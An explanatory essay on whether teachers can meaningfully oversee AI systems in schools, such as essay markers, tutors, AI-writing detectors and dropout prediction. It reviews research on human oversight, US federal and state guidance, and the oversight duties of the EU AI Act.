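# Whether teachers can provide meaningful human oversight of AI in schools

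## What human oversight means and which AI systems schools use

Human oversight of AI in schools means that a person, usually a teacher, monitors what an AI system produces and can correct, ignore or stop it. In a simple case, a 14-year-old hands in an essay on the causes of the First World War, and software gives it 6 out of 10 and comments that the argument is clear but the second paragraph lacks evidence. His teacher, who has 28 more essays to get through, sees the score and comment on her screen. She can accept them, edit them, or discard them and mark the essay herself before releasing the result to him.

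Suppose an AI system marks down a student's essay for lacking evidence in the second paragraph, and a teacher has to approve the mark. If she reads the essay and finds evidence there, she can correct the mark before it reaches the student. If she approves it without reading the essay, which is usually called rubber-stamping, the student gets the same mark the AI would have given without her, but with a teacher's approval. The two cases may look identical in the school's records. Education policymakers in the United States and Europe rely on teachers to check the AI's work carefully, and whether teachers can do so depends a good deal on which AI system they use.

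### Reviewing, watching and deciding

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight broadly enough to cover very different jobs: the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence what the system does or its effects.

One job, known as human in the loop, is to review each output before it takes effect, as the teacher does with the essay. Another, which engineers call human on the loop, is to watch a system while it runs. For example, a teacher might follow a dashboard while thirty students work with an AI tutor, and step in when something looks wrong. A third job is to decide whether the school should use the system at all. That decision comes before any student uses the product, and it usually belongs to a district or a head teacher. It can be hasty. Schools are buying AI tools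 very quickly, often with little independent evidence about long-term learning, according to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, a page from Stanford SCALE, an education research initiative at Stanford University.

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, count only the work of a person on the loop, who stands outside the production process and can prevent, change or override what it produces. A person in the loop is part of that process, because it produces nothing without her. In their view, an approval gate that people pass through as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". They also distinguish between oversight that happens live, afterwards through logs, and in advance, when people set limits on what the system may do.

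Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, defines human oversight more narrowly, as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. He treats the choice to adopt the algorithm as a separate, institutional matter. The broad definition, which includes that choice, suits schools better because a district that declines to buy a bad AI essay marker avoids all of its errors, which no amount of reviewing can achieve.

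### Eight kinds of school AI

AI systems in schools differ in who sees an output first and how long anyone has to intervene before it affects a student. The table shows the usual arrangement, but products vary, and a school can often change the settings.

| System | What it does | Who sees the output first | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning tools for teachers | Drafts lesson plans, quizzes, worksheets and letters | The teacher | When she uses the material, often hours or days later |
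| Chatbots and tutors for students | Answers questions, explains, gives hints | The student | At once |
| Adaptive platforms | Picks the next exercise from the student's earlier answers | The student; the teacher gets a summary later | At once, and again after every answer |
| Automated marking | Scores work and writes comments | The teacher, if the tool holds marks for approval; otherwise the student | On release, or at once |
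| AI-writing detectors | Estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text | Usually the teacher | When she acts on the estimate |
| Exam monitoring | Flags unusual movement, sound or screen activity | An invigilator, or a reviewer at the school or vendor | During the exam, or days later |
| Dropout prediction | Ranks students by their risk of leaving school, using attendance, grades and similar records | An administrator or counsellor | Over weeks or months |
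| Safety monitoring | Scans messages, documents and searches for signs of self-harm or violence | A reviewer at the vendor, or an administrator or counsellor | Within minutes or hours |

Of these systems, only planning tools reliably give the teacher time to review the output before it reaches a student. A student reads a chatbot's answer before the teacher can, so she can follow up afterwards but cannot withhold it. With dropout prediction and safety monitoring, the classroom teacher may be the third or fourth person to hear of an output, if she hears of it at all. A high dropout risk score can also change how several adults treat a student without any of them making a decision that someone else could review.

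The same automated marking software can hold a mark until the teacher approves it or send it straight to the student, depending on a setting. Teachers can leave such settings out even when they design the tools themselves. In *From Misconceptions to Evidence*, Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026) studied four AI learning apps that science teachers sketched at a workshop. All four sketches specified what the student would do and what evidence the app would return. Only two explicitly gave the teacher a power, which was to choose the concepts tested in one app and to do the grading in the other. Four sketches are very few, and a short sketch may omit what its author takes for granted, as the researchers point out. Still, a developer would have had to guess what the teacher could control in the other two.

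### How many teachers and students use AI

About six in ten American schoolteachers use AI in their work, and the share has stopped rising. Surveys by the EdWeek Research Center, part of the trade publication Education Week, put it at 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why*). By November 2026 it had held steady for a year (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*). Gallup found that 59% of educators used AI tools last year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) found 62% among 545 teachers polled in April and May, with a margin of error of five points.

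Other surveys have produced much higher numbers. Microsoft has reported that 88% of educators have used AI for school, and Teachers Pay Teachers, an online marketplace for lesson materials, has reported 80%. aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas* (2026), a catalogue of 360 studies, warns that Microsoft's survey covered six countries and included universities, and that Teachers Pay Teachers polled its own users. Only 81 of the 360 studies are probability surveys, which draw respondents at random and can support an estimate for a whole population.

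AI has spread further in England. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser) reports that in late 2025 only 12% of teachers on Teacher Tapp, an app that surveys thousands of teachers daily, had never used AI for schoolwork, and a majority used it weekly. The best comparison for the rest of Europe is older. In 2024, 32% of lower secondary teachers in the EU used AI, and 14% in France, according to an international OECD survey reported by Euronews (2025). Those figures predate the big jump in American use, so they probably understate use today.

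What teachers do with AI matters more for oversight than how many of them use it. Among the American users in the Ipsos poll, 69% had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials, and 52% had used it to plan lessons. Only 15% had used it for grading or written feedback, or roughly 9% of all teachers. In England, 46% of users had used it for marking, about three times the American share. The difference is hard to interpret. Wespieser describes this marking as "more limited in depth" and concludes that most AI use is outside marking and live teaching, so the 46% may include a lot of occasional or partial use.

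AI-writing detectors are more widely used than AI grading in the United States. In the Ipsos poll, 42% of teachers had never used a detector. Of those who had, 51% relied on it at least a little to decide whether work was the student's own, and 26% relied on it at least a little in grading. None of these surveys covers the systems that a district runs in the background, such as dropout scores, which a teacher may not think of as something she "uses".

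Estimates of how many students use AI depend on what they are asked. RAND, a research organisation, found that the share of high school students using AI for homework rose from 49% to 63% between May and December 2025, and the share of middle school students from 30% to 46% (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026, *More Students Use AI for Homework*, as reported by K-12 Dive, a trade news site). A Pew Research survey found that 54% of American teenagers used chatbots for help with homework (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*). Estimates of AI use for schoolwork of any kind are higher. Stanford's AI Index, an annual compilation of data on the field, puts the share at four in five US students (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear*).

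Schools supply only part of the AI that students use. In the Ipsos poll, 21% of teachers said their school provides AI software for students, and 56% said their students don't use AI in the classroom on any day of a normal week. Together with the student figures, these answers suggest that much of students' AI use happens on products the school did not choose, when no teacher is present.

### What an overseer needs

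Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they ask what a person must have in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions, all of them necessary:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what results from it.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can settle on an action and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the job.
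- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do the job properly.

The teacher with the essay has causal power if her corrected mark is the one that counts. An edit box would give her none if the gradebook restored the machine's score overnight. Sterz and colleagues call options like this pseudo-options. For epistemic access, she needs the essay, the marking scheme and some idea of where the software tends to go wrong. She does not need to understand the model's inner workings, because she only has to know enough for the decision she is making. She needs to know more when the stakes are higher, as with an alert about self-harm compared with a vocabulary quiz.

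Attention and motivation are harder to maintain. By the twenty-eighth essay a teacher is tired, and Sterz and colleagues expect exhaustion to weaken oversight, along with time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against other evidence. Teachers also face a role conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe, in which the person who oversees a system also relies on it to get her own work done. A teacher who uses an essay marker to save time loses some of that time with each essay she rereads. Making her answerable for the result may make her more attentive, but if she must file a report whenever she overrides the software, she may let a doubtful mark stand.

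A university study shows that people overseeing AI can lose motivation even under a light load. Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight tutors on a statistics course, who had to review at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students. The tutors noted what the assistant had done badly and how it should have behaved. They disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. The course team used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Changes to the screen design helped in places. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure whether the work mattered. These tutors were themselves students, and eight of them prove little about schoolteachers, but a schoolteacher who had to review her classes' chats would face more of the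 same repetition.

A second account looks at the whole arrangement around the overseer. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, took up an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons, that humans should keep control of such systems and so remain morally responsible for them. They turned it into four properties that designers can work towards. With the essay marker as the example, they are:

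1. *The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it may operate.* A school might allow the marker for practice essays and forbid it for final grades.
2. *The humans and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the task.* This fails if the software's 6 mostly reflects vocabulary and length while the teacher takes it to mean quality of argument.
3. *A person's responsibility is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.*
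4. *Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.* Someone can follow the mark back to a person who knew that she was answerable for it.

The property about responsibility applies to the school as well as the teacher. If the teacher cannot control the outcome, the school has to give her more control or hold her less responsible. Otherwise she becomes what scholars call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented.

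Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) applied these four properties to education in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, after a workshop of researchers in June 2025. The participants judged oversight "necessary but insufficient" for keeping teachers and students in charge. They worried that schools under pressure to cut costs would drift towards full automation, and they thought good oversight needs a combination of teaching, technical and subject expertise that few individuals have. But they also argued that automating some tasks with no human check could leave teachers with more control over their work, if it frees them for things that matter more than checking.

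### Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that such conditions can fix the policy. He reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and compared the tasks they set for people with research on how people behave. He found that the great majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably do any of these tasks. Training reduces the tendency to defer to the algorithm but does not remove it. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. When people do override algorithms, they often make the decision worse.

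He also argues that the rules themselves do damage. An official with doubts about an algorithm can approve it anyway, on the grounds that a human will check the results. When it fails, people blame the front-line employee rather than the officials who bought the system and the vendor that built it. In one of his examples, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

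Green includes teachers among the public employees he discusses, along with judges, police officers and social workers. By his reasoning, a school that would not trust the essay marker without a teacher needs evidence that the teacher corrects its flaws. Without that evidence, the school should improve the tool or stop using it. Green would require public agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, show that the proposed human checks work, and win public approval before using it.

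Green's evidence comes largely from risk scores and similar forecasts, where the person deciding has no way to look up the right answer. A teacher marking an essay can check more easily, because she has the whole text and knows what she taught and to whom. Sterz and colleagues take his criticism seriously but call the research mixed, and they cite cases in which human operators did catch automated errors. Green's criticism therefore applies more strongly to dropout prediction, which is similar to the tools he examined, than to marking, though his point about blame applies to both.

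### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case for relying on a teacher looks like this:

1. AI systems in schools make errors that can harm students.
2. A teacher is in a position to catch those errors.
3. She has the time to check for them.
4. She has the information that checking requires.
5. She can recognise an error when she meets one.
6. She can act on it, by correcting, ignoring or stopping the system.
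7. Therefore her presence protects students.

The argument also takes for granted that she wants to do all this, which is the condition Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

The argument fails for any system for which even one premise is false. If premise 1 is false, students need no protection from that system's errors. The other five premises are all necessary, and strength in one does not make up for the failure of another. For example, a teacher with enough time, full information and good judgment cannot protect students if the district's software discards her corrections. Which premise fails also varies by system. A chatbot that a student uses at home late in the evening fails premise 2. An AI-writing detector that returns only a percentage gives the teacher little to check it against, which puts premise 4 in doubt. A lesson plan that a teacher drafts with AI on Sunday for use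 on Tuesday may satisfy every premise. Whether teachers can oversee AI therefore depends on the system and the school.

If a teacher cannot provide meaningful oversight, the school can no longer give that oversight as its reason for thinking the system is safe. This does not prove that the system harms anyone, since the vendor may have tested it well or students may have a good route of appeal.

The premises can also be only partly true, and small shortfalls compound. Suppose a marking tool makes 100 harmful errors in a year and the teacher is in a position to catch 90 of them. She has time to check 90% of those, adequate information on 90% of the ones she checks, and so on through premise 6. Although each premise nearly holds, she corrects only 59 errors. The other 41 reach students with her approval or without her knowledge.

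## What American policy expects of teachers

No federal rule requires American teachers to check what AI produces. The federal government has instead issued advice, asking a great deal of teachers in 2023 and much less by 2026, and most states have added advice of their own. Teachers need time, information and power to check AI output carefully, but American policy has mostly left open who should provide these.

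### Humans in the loop

The advice starts with the U.S. Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023), which drew on four listening sessions with more than 700 people. The Department called on everyone in education to adopt "humans in the loop" as a key criterion for using AI, and it wanted policymakers to make this a requirement. The report could not impose that requirement itself, since its contents "do not have the force and effect of law".

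By "humans in the loop" the Department meant much more than checking each output. It described three loops that teachers belong in, and used a chatbot to show what each would involve:

1. *Teaching from moment to moment.* Teachers show students how to use the chatbot safely, monitor what they do with it and help when something goes wrong.
2. *Planning and reflecting.* Teachers who draft lessons with the chatbot work out together which prompts are effective and how to find the flaws in what comes back.
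3. *Designing, choosing and evaluating the tools.* Teachers help to shape a homework chatbot before any student uses it, and again when it needs improvement.

For teachers to do these jobs, the Department argued, AI tools have to be inspectable, explainable and overridable. If a maths program keeps giving a student remedial exercises, his teacher should be able to see this, find out why, and give him something else. The teacher may well be right to override the program. The Department pointed out that some adaptive products looked only at a student's last three maths problems and ignored information such as his special education plan. Klein (2023), in *Teachers Must Be Central to Unlocking How AI Can Improve Learning*, added that software that measures reading fluency may misjudge a student if it wasn't trained on his regional accent.

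The Department added that teachers need protection against repercussions when they overrule an AI system. Without that protection, a new teacher who fears repercussions is unlikely to use an override button.

The Department hoped that AI would reduce teachers' workload, citing a suggestion by the consultancy McKinsey that technology could cut weekly preparation from 11 hours to 6. Teachers were working about 50 hours a week and spending less than half of that time with students. But the Department also warned that putting teachers in the loop could create more work if schools did it badly, and that tools offering teachers real choices take them significant time to set up. It told education leaders to ask whether new duties would cancel out the time that AI saved. It also asked, without answering, whether there might be ways to compensate teachers who help to shape AI tools.

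The Department concluded that even teachers who had time would need training in when to rely on their own judgment. It described research in which people followed a robot's directions during a simulated fire, even though the researchers had told them that the robot was broken and its advice was obviously wrong. Training is a sensible response, although by Green's account it only partly solves the problem.

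### Whether every tool needs a human

In *The Department of Education Shouldn't Treat Human in the Loop as a Silver Bullet*, Diebold, writing on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the Department had asked for too much oversight and that human involvement should not be the default for every use of AI in education.

The Department had written that it wanted AI in schools to be "more like an electric bike and less like robot vacuums", because a cyclist stays in control while the motor lightens the work, but a robot vacuum works without its owner's involvement or oversight. Diebold replied that people do oversee the vacuum, since they decide where to use it and what kind of cleaning it does, even though they don't take part in the cleaning. She thought much remedial and after-school learning could work the same way. If a person had to take part in everything an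 AI tutor did after school, she argued, students with no parent or guardian to help them with homework might have nobody to turn to.

A tutor that gives hints on fractions homework at eight in the evening is a low-stakes tool of this kind. A bad hint may waste ten minutes of the student's time, or leave him with a wrong idea about denominators that his teacher has a fair chance of noticing in class that week. If she had to approve each hint first, he would get it the next morning, too late to help. Diebold is right about this tool. The teacher can still choose which exercises it covers and read a sample of conversations later. The stakes are no longer low if a student types something about self-harm, so the school can also insist on a product that alerts an adult when this happens.

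The objection is much weaker for a model that recommends which students should take advanced maths. A mistake can affect a student for years, and his parents may never learn of it. The school usually has weeks to decide, so a teacher can review the recommendation without delaying anything. The teacher may also know things that are missing from the data, such as that the student was out of school for a month while his mother was ill. However, Green's evidence on forecasts of this kind suggests that the teacher may well miss the mistake.

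Diebold's high-stakes example is harder to dismiss. In 2018, Boston's public schools proposed using an algorithm from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to plan school buses. The system people had designed gave early start times more often to poorer and minority students. The algorithm spread the better times evenly across the major racial groups, but the public objected strongly to a method that seemed opaque, and the district dropped the plan. The case is good evidence that human decisions can be less fair than an algorithm's. It is weaker evidence against human oversight, because the public opposed adopting the plan at all, and nobody proposed that a teacher approve each bus route.

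The U.S. Department of Education disagreed with Diebold more strongly in its *Handout* on the report than in the report itself. The *Handout* said that people must be in the loop "whenever AI is applied" to notice patterns and automate educational processes. In the report, the Department accepted that teachers cannot be on call at all hours, and suggested that they specify the hints and feedback they want an AI homework assistant to give. It also set out a range of arrangements, based on the work of the education researcher Inge Molenaar. These run from tools that only inform the teacher to tools to which she delegates broadly, with clear rules for when the tool must alert her and when she takes back control. The Department advised particular care with highly consequential decisions, such as course placement and disciplinary referrals.

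That is close to what Diebold wanted. It also means that the phrase "humans in the loop" alone gives a teacher very little guidance on which outputs she has to review.

### The letter of July 2025

In March 2025, the Trump administration closed the Office of Educational Technology, which wrote the 2023 report. K-12 Dive reported that over 400 school district leaders later wrote to Congress about the loss of federal leadership, including guidance on responsible AI use. In April, the president signed an executive order to bring AI into schools. Education Secretary Linda McMahon followed it on 22 July with a "Dear Colleague" letter, which the Department commonly uses to explain its policy to the organisations it funds.

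The letter, which is mainly about money, confirmed that schools may spend existing federal grants on AI if they follow the rules of each grant. The guidance, quoted in Campus Technology's *ED Issues Guidance on the Use of Federal Grant Funds* (2025), gave its purpose as "to support improved outcomes for learners through the responsible integration of artificial intelligence". Schools can buy teaching materials that adapt to each learner in real time, and tutoring systems that work with or without a human tutor. They can also pay for predictive models, similar to those that predict dropout, that help staff find students who need more advice or support.

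McMahon also listed five principles for responsible use. AI projects should be educator-led, ethical, accessible to people with disabilities, transparent, and compliant with data protection law. *Using Federal Funds to Support AI in Education*, North Dakota's summary of the letter, describes the first principle as "AI supports teachers, tutors, advisors, and leaders". It also states that AI should not replace educators.

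"Educator-led" could describe a project in which administrators choose an AI tutor and teachers switch it on, since administrators are educators too, or one in which teachers can see and change every recommendation. North Dakota's summary doesn't specify which it means, or mention overriding an output. In its own announcement of the letter, the U.S. Department of Education stressed the need to involve the people affected by a new technology, "especially parents", in decisions about adopting it.

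It is also unclear how binding the principles are. The law firm AALRR, in *Dear Colleague Letter Issued by U.S. Department of Education* (2025), told school districts that any AI project using federal funds must strictly adhere to them, and emphasised data privacy, accessibility and stakeholder engagement. Federal statutes cover privacy and accessibility, but none obviously requires AI use to be "educator-led", so a district that ignored that principle would probably face no penalty for that alone.

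Some supporters of the letter wanted firmer conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Implementation is Essential Education Infrastructure* called for districts to show they were ready, including that they had prepared their teachers, before receiving federal money for AI. It also proposed contracts in which at least 40% of a vendor's payment would depend on results for students. A vendor whose AI tutor didn't help students learn would then be paid less, even if no teacher had noticed the problem.

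### The grant priority of April 2026

The U.S. Department of Education had a chance to set conditions when it made AI a priority for its discretionary grants, which it awards by competition. It proposed the priority in July 2025 and issued the final version, *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), on 13 April 2026.

A priority does not itself provide funding. When the Department opens a grant competition, it can consider only applications that meet the priority, give those applications an advantage, or simply invite them. A project meets the priority by doing at least one of 22 listed activities. These include training teachers in the fundamentals of AI, using AI to reduce administrative work, and bringing adaptive software, virtual teaching assistants, tutoring and data analytics into classrooms. Another is to "Use AI technology to improve teacher training and evaluation".

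Nothing on the list requires that teachers review AI outputs or be able to override them. The Department can add requirements in the notice for a particular competition, but unless it does, a district could gain points for an AI tutor without explaining who will oversee it.

Richard Culatta, the head of the education association ISTE+ASCD, said in *The Ed. Dept. Wants to Steer Grant Money to AI* (Langreo, 2025) that the item on teacher evaluation was a good idea and that people often leave it out. The Department was more wary in 2023, when it warned that data from an AI assistant, such as what a teacher says in class or which materials she searches for, could help the assistant serve her but could also let others monitor her, with consequences for her. When AI helps to evaluate a teacher, she needs somebody to check its output. Being evaluated this way may also make her a worse overseer,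 because a teacher whose appraisal depends partly on a system's data has a reason not to be seen challenging that system.

More than 300 parties commented on the proposal. The table shows the requests that bear most on oversight and how the Department replied.

| What commenters asked for | How the Department replied |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for privacy and security, with guidelines and oversight to ensure ethical and effective use | States and localities are best placed to decide how to ensure safety; it "declines to enact requirements at the federal level" |
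| Notice to parents, their consent, and a right to opt out | The same |
| Compulsory bias testing, and documentation of a system's data, limits and biases for high-stakes decisions | Existing laws and grant rules already apply, and further documentation rules would duplicate them; it added the words "and ethical" to the priority |
| Clear policies or national standards for age-appropriate AI learning | Families and those closest to students should decide; it added "age-appropriate" and an item on training teachers |
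| A framework for judging whether AI tools work | It will consider evidence requirements competition by competition |

The request for documentation mattered most for teachers. The commenter gave grading, placement and evaluations as examples of high-stakes decisions. A teacher who has to approve a placement would be in a much better position if she had a page describing what data the model used and where it tends to go wrong. One of the existing rules that the Department cited in reply requires grant recipients to give federal agencies access to contract records, which may help an auditor but gives the teacher no information.

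In EdTrust's *Joint Comment on the Secretary's Supplemental Priority on Artificial Intelligence in Education*, several other groups asked for clear, accessible training so that teachers could use AI safely and evaluate it critically. They also wanted the Department to encourage or require grant recipients to study AI's effects in their classrooms. The new item on training partly meets the first request. It covers age-appropriate teaching about AI and attention to students' safety when schools select tools, but not how to catch a tool's mistakes in daily use.

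In 2023 the Department itself observed that the speed and complexity of the technology were making it hard for local leaders to make informed decisions. That is a drawback of leaving safety rules to states and localities, though there is a reasonable case for doing so, because schools and students differ a lot and a national rule about such a new technology could quickly become outdated. Culatta saw a related weakness in the draft priority. He told Langreo that its goals were fine but assumed that the AI tools "are actually performing as they should".

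In a television interview in August 2026, McMahon praised the growing use of AI in classrooms but acknowledged that there was little evidence yet of how it affects learning, Salon (2026) reported. Her example was Alpha School in Austin, Texas, where students spend the first two hours of the day at computers with headphones on while teachers monitor their progress. By then, according to Salon, the Department was calling for "guardrails" but had not defined them.

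### What states and districts have added

Far more states have issued guidance on AI in schools than have enacted policy on it. *How State Policy Can Help Teachers Use AI Well*, published by the National Association of State Boards of Education, counted 35 states and territories with official guidance by December 2025. The guidance was non-binding and typically offered broad principles. Education Week (2026) counted at least seven states that had enacted a policy on AI by June 2026, although legislators had proposed more than 50 bills on AI in education the year before.

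Ohio has the clearest mandate among them, as it requires every district to have an AI policy. That requirement falls on districts and doesn't by itself determine which outputs a teacher must review. According to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Federal Formula Grants and Ohio's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, districts may use several federal grants for AI work, so some money is available to those that want to take the task seriously.

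States also differ in whom they ask to examine AI, and at what point:

| State | What the state does | Who examines the AI, or helps with it |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Requires each district to have an AI policy | Each district makes its own arrangements |
| Delaware | Runs an AI Assurance Lab that evaluates tools for district and school leaders | Teachers give their views on whether a product is safe and how much it improves learning |
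| Utah | Negotiates lower prices for selected AI tools and has run workshops on planning lessons with AI | The state education department vets the tools |
| Washington | Pays for technology and AI staff in nine regional offices | Regional staff help districts with training and troubleshooting |
| North Dakota | Summarises the federal letter | Educators lead, in a sense that the summary leaves open |

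Delaware comes closest to the third loop in the 2023 report, because teachers have a say before a school adopts a product. One careful evaluation could spare hundreds of teachers from discovering the same flaw separately, but it can't show whether a particular mark is right. Utah's vetting has the same advantage and limit. About a quarter of Utah's teachers attended the state's workshops, which covered lesson planning, where review is already easiest.

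As NASBE and Education Week describe them, none of these state measures sets aside working time for checking AI, gives teachers access to the data behind an output, or lets them refuse to use a tool. Washington's regional staff may save teachers some time by solving technical problems, but that depends on how many schools each office serves. The NASBE researchers recommend that states provide "guardrails rather than mandates" and leave teachers room to experiment because, they say, the technology keeps changing and districts and schools make the daily decisions. They also want states to help districts vet tools and to set clear standards for privacy and student safety.

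Some districts have filled in the details themselves. In a survey of districts that had adopted AI early, 60% had an AI policy in autumn 2025 and 67% had guidance on how staff should use AI. But in a national survey, only 45% of principals reported any policy or guidance from their school or district. In the 2023–24 school year, suburban, mostly white and low-poverty districts were about twice as likely to train their teachers in AI as urban, rural or high-poverty ones.

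District leaders told the NASBE researchers that they wanted more explicit guidance from their states, especially on what responsible use means. The federal Department considers safety a matter for states and localities. In a district that has no written guidance, teachers decide which AI outputs to check, and they make that decision between lessons.

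## What European law and guidance expect of teachers

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require European schools that use AI to grade exams to put trained people in charge of overseeing it. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed it. Until it takes effect, European teachers, like American ones, rely mostly on guidance.

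The Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, usually a vendor, and the deployer, usually a school or school authority. The provider makes the system and must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer uses the system and must assign people to oversee it. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a school first has to work out whether it uses one.

### Which school systems are high-risk

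Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI. Point 3 covers systems intended for four purposes in education:

1. *Admission*: determining who gets into a school or course, or assigning students to schools.
2. *Evaluation*: evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns next.
3. *Level*: assessing what level of education a student should receive or will be able to access.
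4. *Exam monitoring*: watching for prohibited behaviour during tests.

A system on this list can still escape the high-risk label if it doesn't materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026), a handbook for teachers and school leaders, explains the four exceptions in Article 6(3). A system needs to fit only one:

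- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It only prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an applicant's documents.

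None of these exceptions covers a system that profiles people, which in EU data protection law means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their behaviour or reliability. The vendor judges whether an exception applies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, but doesn't need an authority's approval first.

The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page on its help site for the AI Act, applies these rules to particular products. The Commission issued its guidelines on classification as a draft in May 2026, so a school should look for a later version before relying on any one example. The examples on marking and tutoring are these:

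| Tool | Status | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests, quizzes and exams that count towards a final evaluation | High-risk | It affects students' final grades |
| Learning assistant that reports on each student after every unit, with grades, strengths and weaknesses | High-risk | Teachers also use the reports when they decide grades |
| Language app that students choose to use by themselves | Not covered | The school doesn't require it, and it leads to no certificate |
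| Pronunciation or reading tool that gives feedback to students only | Not covered | Educators don't use the feedback for grading |
| Learning companion that adapts materials for students with dyslexia, autism or ADHD | Not covered | It informs teaching but isn't meant to assess learning |
| Calculator that averages a year's grades by weight | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Checker that suggests corrections to an exam a teacher has written | Exempt | Improves finished human work |
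| Tool that flags unusual patterns in a teacher's grading | Exempt | Detects patterns, and a person investigates |

Whether a marking or tutoring tool is high-risk depends mostly on whether its output contributes to a grade. Comments on a practice essay may matter little legally until the teacher uses them to decide what goes on a student's report. This is a sensible way to separate high stakes from low ones, but it means a school can change a tool's legal status just by changing how teachers use it.

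The test is less clear for adaptive platforms, which score each answer to pick the next exercise. Annex III classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk even when the results are used only to steer learning, and that fits an adaptive maths program fairly well. Yet the European Commission places the learning companion outside the list, even though the companion builds a personal learning pathway for each student. A school that requires every student to use an adaptive platform can't be sure whether a regulator would class the platform as high-risk.

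Some systems that could seriously harm a student are probably not covered. The Commission leaves out software that checks homework for plagiarism, because students do homework unsupervised rather than in a monitored test. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI-writing detectors, unless the teacher uses the result to lower a grade, which might make the detector part of evaluation. Systems that monitor corridors and cafeterias for bullying are also outside the education list, although they can still be high-risk if they identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. The Commission's handbook for educators, however, describes "behavioural monitoring" in general as high-risk, which could confuse a head teacher who also consults the list.

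One of the exemptions is hard to defend. In the Commission's example, an invigilator at an online test suspects that a student is copying and uses an AI system to check. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission treats this as improving the result of a completed human activity, so the system isn't high-risk. But when the report arrives, the invigilator hasn't yet decided what to do, and he may well base his decision on it. The analysis also looks a lot like profiling, which would rule out the exemption. If the exemption stands, the vendor has no duty under the Act to help him resist automation bias when he is most exposed to it.

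### When a school uses an ordinary chatbot to mark

The four categories depend on what a system is intended to do, and the maker of a general chatbot doesn't usually intend it to grade exams. Under Article 25 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* summarises for the education technology industry, anyone who repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. A school that uses a general chatbot to grade exams could therefore take on the design, testing and documentation duties that a vendor would normally have, and very few schools could meet them.

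The school might not get much help from the company that made the chatbot. Under the text that the European Union adopted in 2026, the original provider must normally give a new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures. It owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and a sentence in the chatbot's terms of use may be enough to specify this.

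A teacher who pastes exam answers into her private chatbot account might herself be the deployer if the school neither knows about the chatbot nor permits it. Under the definition quoted by the German technology association VDE, a deployer can be a "natural or legal person" that uses AI under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Marking is professional work, so that exception doesn't cover it. A school that wants to avoid making her the deployer needs to tell her clearly which tools she may use for grading.

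### What the vendor must build in

Article 13 requires the vendor of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the school to interpret its output. The vendor must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it can cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. The U.S. Department of Education declined to require similar documentation for its AI grants.

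Article 14 deals with oversight itself. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the vendor must make it possible for the people overseeing the system to:

1. understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
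5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The vendor can build the necessary oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the school to carry out, or do both. For an essay-marking tool, a built-in measure might be a setting that holds every mark until a teacher releases it. A measure for the school might be to have a second teacher mark one essay in ten without seeing the tool's score.

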